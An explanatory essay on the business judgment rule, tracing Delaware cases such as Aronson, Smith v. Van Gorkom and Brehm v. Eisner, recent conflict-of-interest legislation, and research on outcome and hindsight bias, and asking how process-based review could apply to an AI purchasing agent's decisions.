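# Judging AI Decisions by Their Process: The Business Judgment Rule as a Model

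## How courts review directors' decisions

The business judgment rule is a doctrine of corporate law that limits what a court will examine when shareholders challenge a decision by their company's directors. The court examines how the directors reached the decision: whether they informed themselves, whether they were honest, and whether they stood to gain personally. If it is satisfied on these points, it does not review the decision itself, even if the decision lost a great deal of money. In *AI & The Business Judgment Rule*, Helleringer and Möslein (2025) find the principle in a 1924 Delaware judgment and note that most jurisdictions now have the rule or an equivalent.

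A reviewer could in principle treat an AI system's decisions the same way, though no court appears to have applied the rule to an AI as the decision-maker. Whether this would be a good idea depends on how the rule works for directors. Most of the detail comes from Delaware, which *Delaware's Business Judgment Rule and Varying Standards of Judicial Review* (Warren and Aronstam, 2007) describes as the leading forum for corporate law in the United States.

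### Duties, and the tests courts apply to them

A fiduciary is someone who has power over another person's affairs and must use it for that person's benefit. Directors are fiduciaries because they run a business with other people's money. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, the board manages the corporation or directs those who do, and shareholders who dislike a decision can't simply overrule it.

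Directors owe two main duties. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they act and to deliberate as carefully as the decision requires. The duty of loyalty requires them to put the company's interest ahead of any personal interest that the shareholders don't share. A director who approves a merger without reading the terms may have breached the duty of care. If she approves it because the buyer has promised her a job, she may have breached the duty of loyalty, even if she read the terms carefully.

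In most areas of law, courts judge people by roughly the same standard they ought to follow. A driver ought to drive carefully, and when someone sues him, the court asks whether he did. Melvin Eisenberg, an American law professor, argued that corporate law is different. *The Divergence of Standards of Conduct and Standards of Review* (Eisenberg 1993) distinguishes what a decision-maker ought to do (the standard of conduct) from the test a court applies afterwards (the standard of review), and examines why the two differ for directors. *The Duty of Care in American Corporate Law* (Eisenberg 2004), the source of the driver example, adds a distinction between how directors decide and what they decide. Directors ought to follow a reasonable process and make a reasonable decision, but courts review the process fairly strictly and the quality of the decision only very loosely.

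Delaware's judges have adopted the distinction. In *In re Trados* (2013), excerpted in Open Casebook's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors*, the Court of Chancery, the state's specialist trial court for corporate cases, explained that every test a court applies is easier on directors, and harder on the shareholders who sue them, than the standard of conduct would be. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Three Fiduciaries of Delaware Corporate Law* (2020) disagrees, calling the divergence "ostensible" and charging Eisenberg with an error. But the distinction still describes what a plaintiff has to prove. A director can win under the business judgment rule despite falling short of what she ought to have done, though such a win is often misread as a sign that she behaved well.

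### The presumption, and how a plaintiff rebuts it

The standard statement of the rule comes from *Aronson v. Lewis*, a 1984 Delaware Supreme Court case. Harry Lewis, a stockholder in Meyers Parking System, objected to what the board had given Leo Fink, a director who owned 47% of the shares: an employment contract at $150,000 a year plus a percentage of the profits, consulting fees for life after that, and $225,000 in interest-free loans. Lewis said that Fink, who was 75, did little or no work for the money.

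The court held that judges must begin by presuming that directors "acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief" that they were serving the company. Anyone who challenges the decision must establish facts that rebut this presumption. Lewis faced this burden at the start of his case because he was suing on the company's behalf, in a derivative suit. The plaintiff in such a suit must first ask the board to bring the claim itself, unless asking would be futile. Lewis hadn't asked. The trial court excused him, but the Supreme Court reversed because he needed to allege particular facts that raised a reasonable doubt about whether the rule protected the board. That is a demanding requirement for someone who was never in the boardroom. Fink's 47% holding was not enough, and neither was the assertion that he had personally picked every director. The court sent the case back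 so that Lewis could amend his complaint.

Before considering whether the business judgment rule has been rebutted, a court must find that the board made a decision. The rule covers a deliberate choice not to act, but it does not protect a board that never considered the matter.

Once there is a decision to review, a plaintiff can attack the presumption through the information behind it. *Aronson* requires directors to inform themselves of "all material information reasonably available to them", and it sets the threshold for liability at gross negligence, a degree of carelessness well beyond an ordinary lapse. (*Smith v. Van Gorkom*, decided the following year, showed that a respectable board could fail this test.)

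A plaintiff can also show a conflict of interest. A director is interested if she stands on both sides of the deal or expects a personal financial benefit from it that the shareholders don't get. She lacks independence if she is controlled by or beholden to someone with such an interest. Delaware courts assess each director individually to determine whether a majority of the board is disinterested and independent. As Warren and Aronstam explain, the judge asks whether the financial interest influenced this particular director, or probably would, rather than whether it would have influenced a hypothetical reasonable director.

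Bad faith, meaning roughly a knowing disregard of one's duties, also rebuts the presumption, but it is harder to prove than gross negligence. In the Citigroup litigation of 2009, for example, shareholders sued the bank's directors over its enormous losses on subprime mortgages, alleging that the board had ignored public warning signs. Citigroup's charter shielded its directors from damages for carelessness alone, so the plaintiffs had to allege bad faith. As Aronstam and Ross (2010) recount in *Retracing Delaware's Corporate Roots Through Recent Decisions*, the Court of Chancery dismissed the claim. The warnings showed that the market was getting worse, but not that the directors knew of the coming losses and consciously disregarded them.

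The plaintiff's remaining option is to attack the decision itself, which requires showing that it had no rational business purpose. Eisenberg observes that this is a low bar for directors, since people often call one another's choices unreasonable but hardly ever call them irrational. Still, some decisions fail. In *Selheimer v. Manganese Corporation of America* (Pennsylvania, 1966), the court held managers liable for continuing to put company funds into a plant that they knew could not run at a profit, partly because it lacked a railroad siding and proper storage. The managers could offer no explanation. In the Citigroup case, one claim survived the motion to dismiss. It concerned a retirement package for the chief executive worth $68 million plus other benefits, which the judge thought might exceed the most that any board could honestly regard as pay.

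If none of these attacks succeeds, the presumption stands and the case ends without the court weighing the merits of the decision.

### When the presumption falls

If a plaintiff rebuts the presumption, the burden shifts to the directors to prove that the transaction was entirely fair, in both how they conducted it and its price. A board that honestly believed the deal was fair can still lose, because under this standard the judge examines the deal itself.

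Eisenberg's example, the litigation over the sale of Technicolor, went through both stages. Goldman Sachs, working from limited information, had advised Technicolor's chief executive that $20 to $22 a share was worth pursuing, that $25 might be feasible, and that he should consider other buyers. Six days later he agreed on $23 with Ronald Perelman, who ran the acquiring company. The board met and approved the sale two days after that. Most of the directors had known little or nothing about it before the meeting, and nobody had made a prudent search for alternatives. In 1993 the Delaware Supreme Court held that the board had not reached an informed decision, removed the rule's protection, and required the directors to prove that the deal was fair. The trial court then found the price entirely fair, and the Supreme Court affirmed in 1995. The directors had followed a poor process, but in this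 case the review of substance that the rule normally prevents helped them, and they escaped damages because the result was defensible.

Delaware also has a standard between these two, called enhanced scrutiny. It applies in recurring situations where even directors with no direct financial stake may be tempted to put other interests ahead of the shareholders'. *Unocal* (1985) involved a hostile takeover, in which directors who fight off the bidder may be trying to keep their own seats. *Revlon* (1986) involved the sale of the company, in which managers may favour one buyer out of ego or hope of a job. The directors must show that their motives were proper and that their actions were reasonable in relation to a legitimate aim. This is harder than showing that a decision was rational, but the judge does not have to be satisfied that the price was fair.

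The case law is less tidy than these three tiers suggest. The legal scholar Tomer Stein criticizes courts for using standards of review unpredictably and incoherently. One of his examples is *Coster v. UIP*, in which, on his reading, the Delaware Supreme Court announced a new standard and then seemed to retract it.

Delaware's legislature has since rewritten much of the state's law on conflicts. Senate Bill 21, enacted on 25 March 2025, amended section 144 of the corporation statute to create safe harbours for conflicted transactions. A deal in which a director or officer has an interest can qualify if the interest is disclosed to the board and a majority of the disinterested directors approve the deal, though this is not the only route. Goodwin's *Delaware Creates More Corporate Clarity and Overhauls Rules Governing Conflicted Transactions* (2025) explains that this procedure resembles the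 one in the old section. Compliance used to affect whether the contract was void or voidable, but now it bars both damages and equitable relief, such as an injunction.

The change is larger for controlling stockholders, who have enough voting power to dominate the company. Courts used to relax their scrutiny only if both an independent committee and the minority shareholders had approved a transaction. Either approval is now enough, unless the controller is taking the company private. The amendments also apply retroactively. Shareholders challenged the new provisions under the state constitution, but the Delaware Supreme Court upheld them in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy* on 27 February 2026. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21* reports that the court considered them a legitimate exercise of legislative power that left the Court of Chancery's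 jurisdiction intact. According to Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026), many observers saw the bill as an attempt to keep companies that were thinking of leaving the state.

In Delaware, a conflict of interest used to be the surest way to get a judge to review the substance of a deal. In a growing class of cases, following the right procedure now prevents that review even when there is a conflict. Supporters of the change argued for it partly on commercial grounds.

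### A lenient test, or no test at all

Lawyers disagree about what a court does when it applies the rule. *The Duty of Care and the Business Judgment Rule* describes two competing conceptions in the case law. In the first, the rule is a lenient standard of liability. The judge assesses the directors' conduct but holds them liable only for gross negligence or recklessness, whereas other defendants would be liable for ordinary negligence. In the second, the rule is a doctrine of abstention. The judge checks the preconditions and, if they hold, declines to examine the merits. Stephen Bainbridge, a law professor at UCLA, is most closely associated with the abstention view.

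*Aronson* gives some support to both views, since it refers to gross negligence and also to a presumption that courts will respect. In most cases the directors win under either view, but the two differ when a careful and honest board does something absurd. William Allen, a former head of the Court of Chancery, and two other Delaware judges argued that a court should not even ask whether the decision was rational in such a case. They argued first that disinterested directors who act in good faith and follow a reasonable process cannot make an irrational decision. Eisenberg thinks this is plainly false. He imagines a doctor who studies the literature with care, has no financial stake, and sincerely concludes that a diet cures brain cancer. The judges also argued that the law has no good reason to punish people who satisfied all those conditions. Eisenberg replies that someone who takes on a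 role can be held responsible for performing it badly even when he did his best. He adds that good faith and real inquiry are hard to observe directly, and that an irrational decision is strong, if indirect, evidence that one of them was missing.

Eisenberg's view seems more convincing, and his practical argument gets stronger the harder it is to see how the decision-maker reasons. That is a reason to keep the rationality floor, the minimum check on a decision's substance, in any version of the rule for AI.

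Other countries' rules differ from Delaware's. Germany's Stock Corporation Act contains a business judgment rule, but it leaves the burden of proof on the directors, as Langenbucher (2024) notes in *AI Judgment Rule(s)*. German courts also require so much information before they consider a decision informed that some scholars fear the requirement will undermine the rule. In Australia, section 180(2) of the Corporations Act 2001 treats directors as having met their duty of care if they acted in good faith for a proper purpose, had no material personal interest, informed themselves to the extent they reasonably believed appropriate, and rationally believed the decision was in the company's best interests. Helleringer and Möslein note that directors in Britain and France get similar protection from procedural and evidentiary obstacles to suing them. A legal system can therefore defer to directors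 without the presumption that Delaware chose to make in their favour.

### From directors to AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps and acts through tools, such as a browser or a payment account, with limited supervision. Its principal is the person or firm it acts for, its developer is the firm that builds it, and its deployer is the firm that puts it to use. One party may hold several of these roles, or different parties may hold them. For example, if a bank offers its customers an agent for paying bills, the bank is the deployer, the customer is the principal, and the developer may be a third company. Many agents write out text while they work towards an answer or an action. This text, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, is the closest thing an agent has to the minutes of a board meeting, though it may not accurately show what determined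 the action.

Suppose a manufacturer uses an agent to buy raw materials. The agent commits the firm to a year's supply of copper at a fixed price, and three months later the market price has dropped by a third. Three reviewers might want to know, for different purposes, whether the decision was bad.

One place the agent's decision could be reviewed is a court, if the manufacturer, or a creditor it can no longer pay, sues the developer or the deployer. The agent can't be the defendant, since it has no legal personality and no assets. This weakens the analogy with directors, who made the decision they are sued over and would pay any damages themselves. In the copper case, the agent made the decision but a company is the defendant. The court would therefore consider how the agent weighed the purchase only to help answer a question about the company, such as whether the developer tested the system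 properly or whether the deployer should have let it sign year-long contracts at all.

The manufacturer, or an auditor it hires, may have the simpler question of whether to keep using the agent. Nobody is claiming damages, and the copper contract matters mostly as a sample of how the agent behaves. This reviewer can give the same system the same facts a hundred times and see how often it signs, which no judge can do with a board. The manufacturer also has no obvious reason to begin with a presumption in the agent's favour. Germany's allocation of the burden of proof looks like a better fit, because it would require whoever vouches for the system to show that its process was sound.

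The developer also reviews a very large number of the system's decisions during training. In a common form of training, a person or a program scores the model's behaviour, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scores therefore change the decision-maker more directly than any court judgment changes a director. This makes Eisenberg's distinction between standards of conduct and standards of review harder to maintain. A director learns what she ought to do from her lawyers, her colleagues and her conscience, so a court can apply a laxer test afterwards without lowering her idea of the job. To the extent that a model learns the job from its scores, a lax standard of review in training becomes its standard of conduct.

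## Smith v. Van Gorkom and what counts as an informed decision

Directors lose the protection of the business judgment rule if they decide without informing themselves. The leading case on what this means is *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (488 A.2d 858), which the Delaware Supreme Court decided on 29 January 1985. It concerned the sale of Trans Union, a Chicago company that made most of its money by leasing railcars. The court held the directors liable even though nobody accused them of fraud, bad faith or self-dealing, and the buyer paid almost 50% more than the stock market price. Open Casebook's *The Duty of Care*, which reprints the opinion, describes it as the one case in which Delaware courts imposed damages on disinterested directors for breaching the duty of care.

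### Where the $55 came from

Trans Union had too little taxable income to use all the investment tax credits it was earning. For years it had bought small companies to get more income. Jerome Van Gorkom, the chairman and chief executive, wanted a more permanent solution, and in late August 1980 he and his senior managers talked about selling the company to a firm with plenty of taxable income.

On 5 September the chief financial officer, Donald Romans, raised the possibility of a leveraged buyout, in which the buyer borrows most of the price and repays the loan out of the company's cash flow. His department's rough calculations showed that the cash flow would cover the debt very easily at $50 a share, but only with great difficulty at $60. Romans had not tried to work out what the company was worth. Van Gorkom vetoed a buyout by the managers because they might have a conflict of interest,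 but he said he would take $55 a share for his own 75,000 shares. He was approaching 65, when he had to retire.

He then asked the controller, Carl Peterson, to test a buyout at $55 a share and to keep it from the rest of the staff. At that price the company would cost $690 million. Peterson assumed that the buyer would put in $200 million of its money, and found that $50 million to $80 million of the price would still be unpaid after five years. On Saturday 13 September Van Gorkom took these figures to the home of Jay Pritzker, a takeover specialist he knew socially, and proposed the price himself. Pritzker said he would find $50 more attractive, but they discussed no other number. By Thursday Van Gorkom knew that Pritzker would offer $55 in cash through his family's company, the Marmon Group. Pritzker wanted the board's answer by Sunday evening.

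The $55 figure came from a calculation of how much debt a buyer could carry, and nobody had calculated what the shares were worth to their owners.

### Two hours on a Saturday

Van Gorkom called a board meeting for noon on Saturday 20 September without telling most of the directors what it was about. An hour before it began, he told his senior managers about the deal, and all of them opposed it except the two who already knew. Romans thought the price was too low and said a second study had put the range for a leveraged buyout at $55 to $65. Van Gorkom had not invited the company's investment bank, Salomon Brothers.

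Nine of the ten directors attended the meeting. Van Gorkom spoke for twenty minutes. The directors had no written summary, and copies of the merger agreement arrived too late for anyone to study. Van Gorkom explained that Trans Union could receive competing offers for 90 days but not solicit them, and could give rival bidders only published information. Pritzker would also get the right to buy a million shares at $38, slightly above the market price. Van Gorkom did not mention that he had suggested the $55 price himself, or how he had arrived at it.

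Romans told the board that $55 was within the range of a fair price, but at the beginning of the range. No director asked him why or asked to see his study. According to several directors, the outside lawyer at the meeting advised them that they might be sued if they refused the offer, and that the law did not require a fairness opinion (a banker's written view that a price is fair). The board approved the sale after about two hours. Van Gorkom signed the agreement that evening at a party he hosted for the opening of the Chicago Lyric Opera, though neither he nor any other director had read it.

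### What the majority faulted, and what it left open

The trial judge ruled for the directors, and the Supreme Court reversed by three votes to two. Justice Horsey, writing for the majority, found the directors grossly negligent. They had not learned what part Van Gorkom played in arranging the sale and setting the price, and they did not know the company's intrinsic value. They had also approved the sale in two hours, without prior notice, when there was no emergency.

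The majority accepted that insiders often know a business better than outsiders do, and that a valuation by the company's own managers could have been enough, without an outside valuer. But it criticized the directors for not asking for any valuation. Romans was in the room, and about 36 hours remained before the deadline. If anyone had questioned him, he would presumably have said that his figures were rough, that they measured whether a buyout was feasible, and that most senior managers thought the offer inadequate.

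The directors relied heavily on the premium in Pritzker's offer, which was 48% over the last closing price and 39% over the stock's highest price in the previous six years. The majority replied that a premium over the market price means little to someone who believes the market price is wrong. Van Gorkom and other directors knew that the market had consistently undervalued Trans Union, which they attributed largely to its unused tax credits. The market price was also the price of a single share, whereas Pritzker was buying the whole company.

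The directors also invoked a Delaware statute that protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers. The majority agreed that a report could be informal, but held that it must concern the matter the board is deciding and that directors could not rely on it blindly. Van Gorkom had described an agreement he had never read, and Romans had described a study that did not value the company. *Proceduralism* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) observes that the court gave no importance to the directors' experience and expertise, and found them liable because they moved too quickly and asked no questions.

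The court did not decide whether $55 was a bad price. The plaintiffs had not claimed that it was grossly inadequate, and the majority considered the point irrelevant to whether the board had been informed. The court sent the case back for a hearing on what the shares were worth on 20 September 1980. Damages would be the amount, if any, by which that value exceeded $55. Under this measure, the shareholders would have received nothing if the trial court had valued the shares at $55 or less, even though they had won on liability. The parties settled, so no court decided what the shares were worth.

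### Why the later steps did not cure the decision

The directors argued that the court should consider the four months between the first meeting and the shareholder vote. The trial judge had done so, noting that the board considered the offer three times. The majority called this a post hoc approach. It judged the decision of 20 September on the information reasonably available that day, and asked separately whether the board had repaired the decision afterwards. It accepted that a board can sometimes repair an uninformed decision.

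The first opportunity came in October. News of the sale had caused a revolt among the managers, and the head of the most profitable division warned that fifteen key people would resign. Van Gorkom went back to Pritzker, who agreed to let Trans Union solicit other bids. On 8 October the board approved this change before anyone had written the amendments. The amendments Pritzker delivered two days later permitted solicitation but allowed Trans Union to withdraw only if it had completed a better deal with someone else or signed a definitive agreement for one. Van Gorkom signed them without checking whether they matched what the board had approved.

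Salomon Brothers then contacted more than 150 companies. The buyout firm Kohlberg Kravis Roberts offered $60 a share on 2 December, subject to financing, but withdrew within hours after a key manager dropped out of its group. General Electric's credit arm was willing to offer $2 to $5 more than Pritzker but needed another 60 to 90 days, and Pritzker refused to extend the timetable. The majority concluded that a market test on these terms could not confirm the price.

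On 26 January 1981, with the lawsuit already under way, the board reviewed the deal's history at length and voted again to recommend the sale. The directors were now informed, and knew where the $55 had come from, but the majority held that the vote came too late because the company had already bound itself to Pritzker and could not freely withdraw.

Shareholders approved the merger on 10 February, with 69.9% of the outstanding shares in favour and 7.25% against. The vote could have cured the board's failure if the shareholders had been fully informed. But the documents they received did not disclose that the board had never valued the company, so the court's majority held that the vote did not cure the failure.

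### The case for the directors

Justice McNeilly, in dissent, thought the majority had ignored the directors' experience and their knowledge of the company. The five inside directors had worked for Trans Union for a combined 116 years. The outside directors were four men who had run large companies and an economist who had been dean of the University of Chicago's business school. One of them had been involved in 31 or 32 takeovers. In July the board had reviewed a new five-year forecast, and in August it had received a Boston Consulting Group study, 18 months in preparation, which analysed every subsidiary. The directors had also discussed the tax problem many times. On this view, the two-hour meeting came at the end of a long deliberation. The directors had a cash offer far above the market price and might lose it if they hesitated. In the following months, no bidder made a better firm offer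 that lasted. Justice Christie also dissented, briefly, because he thought the record as a whole supported the directors.

This is a serious argument, because much of what an experienced person knows never appears in the minutes. But the majority answered it well on the question of value. Nobody mentioned the forecast or the consultants' study at the meeting, and the defendants conceded that neither was a valuation. The board had never considered selling the company before, and knowing how to run Trans Union didn't mean the directors knew what a buyer would pay for it.

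The deadline excuses the directors less than it appears to. According to Trans Union's July forecast, the company had enough time to decide what to do with its surplus cash. Nobody asked Pritzker for an extension. Robert Pritzker, co-owner of Marmon, later disputed the court's account of where the deadline came from. In a panel discussion published as *Roundtable Discussion* (Carney, Jacobs and colleagues, 2001), he said that the short timetable was entirely Van Gorkom's idea and that he would have liked longer to examine the company. If he was right, the directors might have got more time by asking their own chairman. He also said he had been told that the Boston Consulting Group had valued the shares at $55, but he was unsure of the details.

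Van Gorkom (1987) argues in *The 'big bang' for director liability* that the directors decided only that the $55 offer was too good to let lapse before the shareholders could consider it, not that the price was fair. He had described the choice to the board in much the same way. The court's majority rejected this defence because Delaware's merger statute requires the board to approve a merger before the shareholders vote on it, and directors can't leave that judgment to the shareholders alone.

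### Critics and defenders

Macey and Miller's *Trans Union Reconsidered* (1988) reports that the case settled for $23.5 million, or about $1.85 for each share in the class. The directors' liability insurance covered $10 million, and the buyers paid most of the rest. On Macey and Miller's account, the directors still had to pay roughly $2.5 million, and Van Gorkom paid the outside directors' part. Robert Pritzker instead recalled that his family covered about $13.5 million because it thought the directors had done nothing wrong, and that it asked each of them to give a tenth of his share to charity. Each director would otherwise have owed about $1.35 million, including the one who had missed the September and October meetings through illness. The court had treated all the defendants alike because their lawyer told it that he saw no distinction between them.

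Daniel Fischel, a law professor, called the ruling "surely one of the worst decisions in the history of corporate law". As Macey and Miller summarize him, he did not believe gross negligence could explain the result on these facts. He feared the case would make managers timid and mergers more expensive, with the extra money going to lawyers and investment bankers. Bayless Manning, who wrote practical advice for directors after the decision, was less alarmed. He expected Delaware's courts not to apply the decision's language strictly and eventually to fit it into the rest of their case law.

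Macey and Miller agreed that the facts fell short of gross negligence, and pointed out that Delaware courts had upheld decisions by boards that seemed no more careful. They thought the case was really about takeovers. When a bidder demands an answer in three days, shareholders may sue the directors for refusing a good price or for accepting before a better one appears. After *Van Gorkom*, a board could reply that it needed time for a proper valuation. Macey and Miller still thought the ruling probably did more harm than good, since the extra time would also help managers fight off bids that shareholders would welcome. They quoted Justice Moore, one of the judges in the majority, who said at a hearing a few months later that there would "never be another *Van Gorkom*".

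*Due Care as a Prerequisite for Protection Under the Business Judgment Rule*, an early law-review note, defends the ruling as consistent with the reason for the rule. If courts should stay out of the merits of a decision, they have to decide liability by looking at how the board made it. The note contrasts the ruling with *Gimbel v. Signal*, a 1974 case about the hurried sale of an oil and gas subsidiary for $480 million. The judge in *Gimbel* doubted that haste and missing information were enough to defeat the rule, and thought the ultimate question was "not one of method, but of value". In *Van Gorkom*, the board's method was enough to make the directors liable. The majority did not present this as a change, and cited *Gimbel* as a case in which gross negligence had outweighed the directors' experience.

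The critics are probably right that the court applied a stricter test than the one it announced. A reviewer who announces a "gross negligence" standard and then punishes ordinary haste gives decision-makers poor guidance. But this objection is mainly about the court's threshold and the size of the penalty, and it does not show that the directors were informed. They accepted a price for the whole company without asking how it had been calculated, and the answer would have changed how they should have interpreted it.

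### Delaware removes the damages

Liability insurance for directors became much more expensive after the ruling, and in 1986 Delaware's legislature added section 102(b)(7) to the state's corporation statute. The section lets a company put a clause in its charter that removes directors' personal liability for damages for breaches of the duty of care. The clause can't cover breaches of loyalty, acts in bad faith, intentional misconduct, knowing violations of law, unlawful dividends, or deals from which the director took an improper personal benefit. Other states passed similar laws. Such clauses are now standard, and Citigroup's charter had one.

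In 2022 Delaware extended the section to officers, but only for claims that shareholders bring directly. A careless officer can still be liable for damages if the company sues, or if a shareholder sues on its behalf.

The legislature left directors' duties unchanged. A careless board still breaches its duty, and a court can still block a deal before it closes, but the directors usually don't have to pay damages themselves. Companies need shareholder approval to adopt the clause that gives directors this protection, and shareholders almost always approve it. They seem to want directors to be careful, but not to be bankrupted for carelessness. Open Casebook suggests reading *Van Gorkom* as a policy experiment, which showed that lawyers and legislators did not want damages on facts like these.

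This separation is useful for judging AI agents. The manufacturer whose agent bought the copper may not want damages, but it needs to know whether the agent informed itself. It can apply the standard from *Van Gorkom* without adopting the penalty.

### How later cases fixed the meaning of process

In *Cede v. Technicolor* (1993), the Delaware Supreme Court held that shareholders rebut the business judgment rule's presumption if they prove that a board was grossly negligent in informing itself, whether or not the decision caused them a loss. The court reversed the trial judge, who had assumed that the board was careless but ruled against the shareholders because they had not shown that the carelessness caused them a loss.

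*Brehm v. Eisner* (2000) dealt with the opposite argument, that directors should lose if their decision was unreasonable, even if they were informed. The Walt Disney Company had hired the talent agent Michael Ovitz as its president in 1995 and dismissed him after fourteen months, and his contract entitled him to severance worth about $130 million. Shareholders complained, among other things, that the board had not exercised "substantive due care". The Delaware Supreme Court said that the business judgment rule contains no such concept and that due care in decision-making means only process due care, although the rule still does not protect irrational decisions.

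The shareholders were allowed to amend their complaint, and the case went to a 37-day trial, which the directors won. The Supreme Court affirmed in 2006. The directors had evidence of more deliberation than Trans Union's board could show. The chairman of the compensation committee, Irwin Russell, wrote a study of the proposed contract and warned that the pay was extraordinary and would attract strong criticism. He brought in a pay consultant, Graef Crystal, and another director, and the three compared values for the stock options under different assumptions. Crystal worried that a $50 million guarantee would let Ovitz collect twice. Russell explained why it would not, and Crystal revised his figures.

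Even so, only three directors knew the terms of the draft contract at that stage. Open Casebook raises the question of whether the two boards' procedures were really so different, and suggests that Delaware's courts have applied the doctrine more leniently over time without changing it. The procedures do seem to differ in at least one important way. At Disney, someone objected to the numbers and someone else had to answer the objection. Romans also had objections, but Trans Union's directors never asked him for them.

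A board must also decide when to stop gathering information. In the 1989 *RJR Nabisco* litigation over the sale of the food and tobacco company, Chancellor William Allen remarked that how much information to gather before deciding is itself a business judgment. More research costs money and delays the decision, and a bidder may leave in the meantime. Hamermesh and Strine (2017) similarly note that directors have to judge how much time each decision deserves, which is one reason judges may be badly placed to say that a decision went wrong for lack of thought.

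Taken too far, this would undo *Van Gorkom*, because a board that learned nothing could claim to have judged that nothing was enough. The two cases are consistent if the court defers only to an actual choice about how much to find out. For example, a board might decide that another week of research is not worth the risk of losing the bidder. There is no sign that Trans Union's directors weighed such a tradeoff. Even a deliberate choice to stop can be grossly negligent if the missing fact is important and someone at the meeting could supply it.

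### The questions to ask of a decision

Together, these cases give a reviewer fairly concrete questions to ask without having to say what the right decision was. The reviewer can put each question to the agent that committed its firm to a year's supply of copper.

- What did the decision-maker know at the time? Trans Union's directors knew the share price and the business, but not what the whole company was worth. For the copper agent, the answer includes the market price, the firm's stocks and its expected needs on the day it signed. It excludes the fall in the price three months later.
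- What else could it have found out cheaply? The directors could have learned the origin of the $55 by asking Van Gorkom. An agent with access to the firm's records can often check a fact in seconds, so it will less often have the excuse that the information was hard to get.
- Which alternatives did it consider? Trans Union's July forecast listed several uses for the company's surplus cash, and selling the company was not among them. In September the board considered only one buyer at one price. The copper agent could have compared a shorter contract, another supplier, or buying at the market price as needed.
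- Whom did it ask? Van Gorkom avoided the people most likely to disagree with him, and the board did not seek them out. An agent might need to consult the purchasing manager before making a commitment of this size.
- How much time did it have, and did it use it? Trans Union's board left some 36 hours unused. Hours are a poor measure for an agent that can read a long contract almost instantly, so the reviewer should ask which further checks the deadline allowed and whether the agent made them.

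## Why judge the process and not the result, and whether the reasons hold for AI

None of the questions drawn from *Van Gorkom* concerns the later fall in the copper price. The manufacturer may find this odd, since the fall cost it money. Judges and legal scholars have defended similar leniency towards directors on several grounds, and *Why agents need discretion* (Engert and Goldlücke, 2016) lists five. Judges know less about business than directors do. They may judge a decision unfairly once they know that it failed. Directors who had to pay for losses would avoid risks that shareholders want them to take. Able people would refuse to serve on boards or would demand more money to do so. Share prices, takeovers and reputation already discipline managers more cheaply than lawsuits can.

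The reasons based on recruitment and market discipline don't easily apply to an AI agent, which can't decline the job and has no career to protect. The other reasons depend on facts about reviewers and decision-makers, and some of those facts change when the decision-maker is an AI.

### How a known result changes a reviewer's judgment

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, tested whether people judge a decision more harshly when it turns out badly. In their first experiment, 20 undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania read 15 short medical cases. In one, a 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. Each student saw the case twice, well apart in the sequence, once with a successful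 operation and once with a death, and each time rated the quality of the thinking behind the decision from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable).

The physician's decision scored 0.85 on average when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Across the matched pairs of cases, the average gap was 0.70 points. Students rated the successful version higher in 44% of pairs and lower in 9%. They rated the two versions the same in the rest, often because they remembered and repeated their earlier answer, so the design probably understated the effect. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether the result should have counted. Seven said it should not, but those seven had rated the successful decisions higher.

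Perhaps the students learned something relevant from the death, for example that the physician had missed a warning sign. Another experiment made this explanation much less plausible by using gambles on a fair roulette wheel. A man chooses between a certain $200 and an 80% chance of $300. On a scale that now ran from 30 to −30, students rated the decision to gamble 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. They rated the decision to take the $200 at 9.3 if they learned that the gamble would have won and 15.1 if they learned that it would have lost. A reviewer can therefore blame someone for a missed profit as well as for a loss.

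Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the first experiment with 692 people recruited online, and registered their hypotheses before collecting the data. They used only the heart case and showed each person a single version, so nobody could compare the two results. They measured the effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of ratings within the groups. The effect was 1.10 when the physician made the decision and 0.77 when the patient did. The figures for the same cases in the original experiment were 0.53 and 0.21, but the designs differed, so the comparison is loose. People rated the decision lower when the patient died, but their average rating was still slightly on the positive side of the scale.

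Unlike the Pennsylvania students, most of these participants thought that the result *should* count. Only 44 said it should not, and they showed the bias too, with a d of 0.64, although a group that small gives only a rough estimate. A company that wants its staff to review an agent's decisions by process can't assume that they already agree with the idea, and persuading them may not remove the bias.

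Outcome bias is closely related to hindsight bias, in which people who know what happened overestimate how predictable it was. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* describes how, in negligence cases, hindsight bias makes an accident look more foreseeable than it was, and outcome bias leads people to assume that whoever caused it was careless. *Heuristics and Biases in the Courts* (Rachlinski 2000) counts nearly 130 experiments on hindsight bias and describes one about legal liability. The subjects heard evidence about a precaution that cost $100,000 a year and would prevent a flood that would do $1 million of damage, so it was worth buying only if the chance of a flood was above 10% a year. Of those who decided in advance, 76% thought a flood too unlikely to justify the cost. Others heard the same evidence but knew that the flood had happened, and 57% of them found it negligent not to have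 taken the precaution.

Warning people about hindsight does little to help. Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* describes a third group, apparently from the same experiment, whose instructions warned against judging with hindsight. In that group, 56% held the city liable, compared with 57.7% of those who got no warning. Rachlinski reports that researchers have also tried paying people for accuracy and having them analyse how events might have gone differently, without much success.

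He argues that courts have adapted by changing the question they ask. In accident cases they exclude evidence of repairs the defendant made afterwards, and in malpractice cases they ask whether the doctor followed medical custom. He counts the protection of directors from liability for negligent business decisions as another adaptation. Bigus and Georgiou, who model the liability of auditors, suggest that a legislature worried about judges' hindsight can cap damages or lower the standard of care to gross negligence, and Delaware has done roughly both for directors.

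Professional judges may be less prone to hindsight bias than these experiments suggest. Engert and Goldlücke cite a 2011 study that Rachlinski co-wrote. It found that judges' rulings on whether police searches were legal did not vary between foresight and hindsight. Rachlinski warns that courts can overreact to the bias by throwing out useful evidence.

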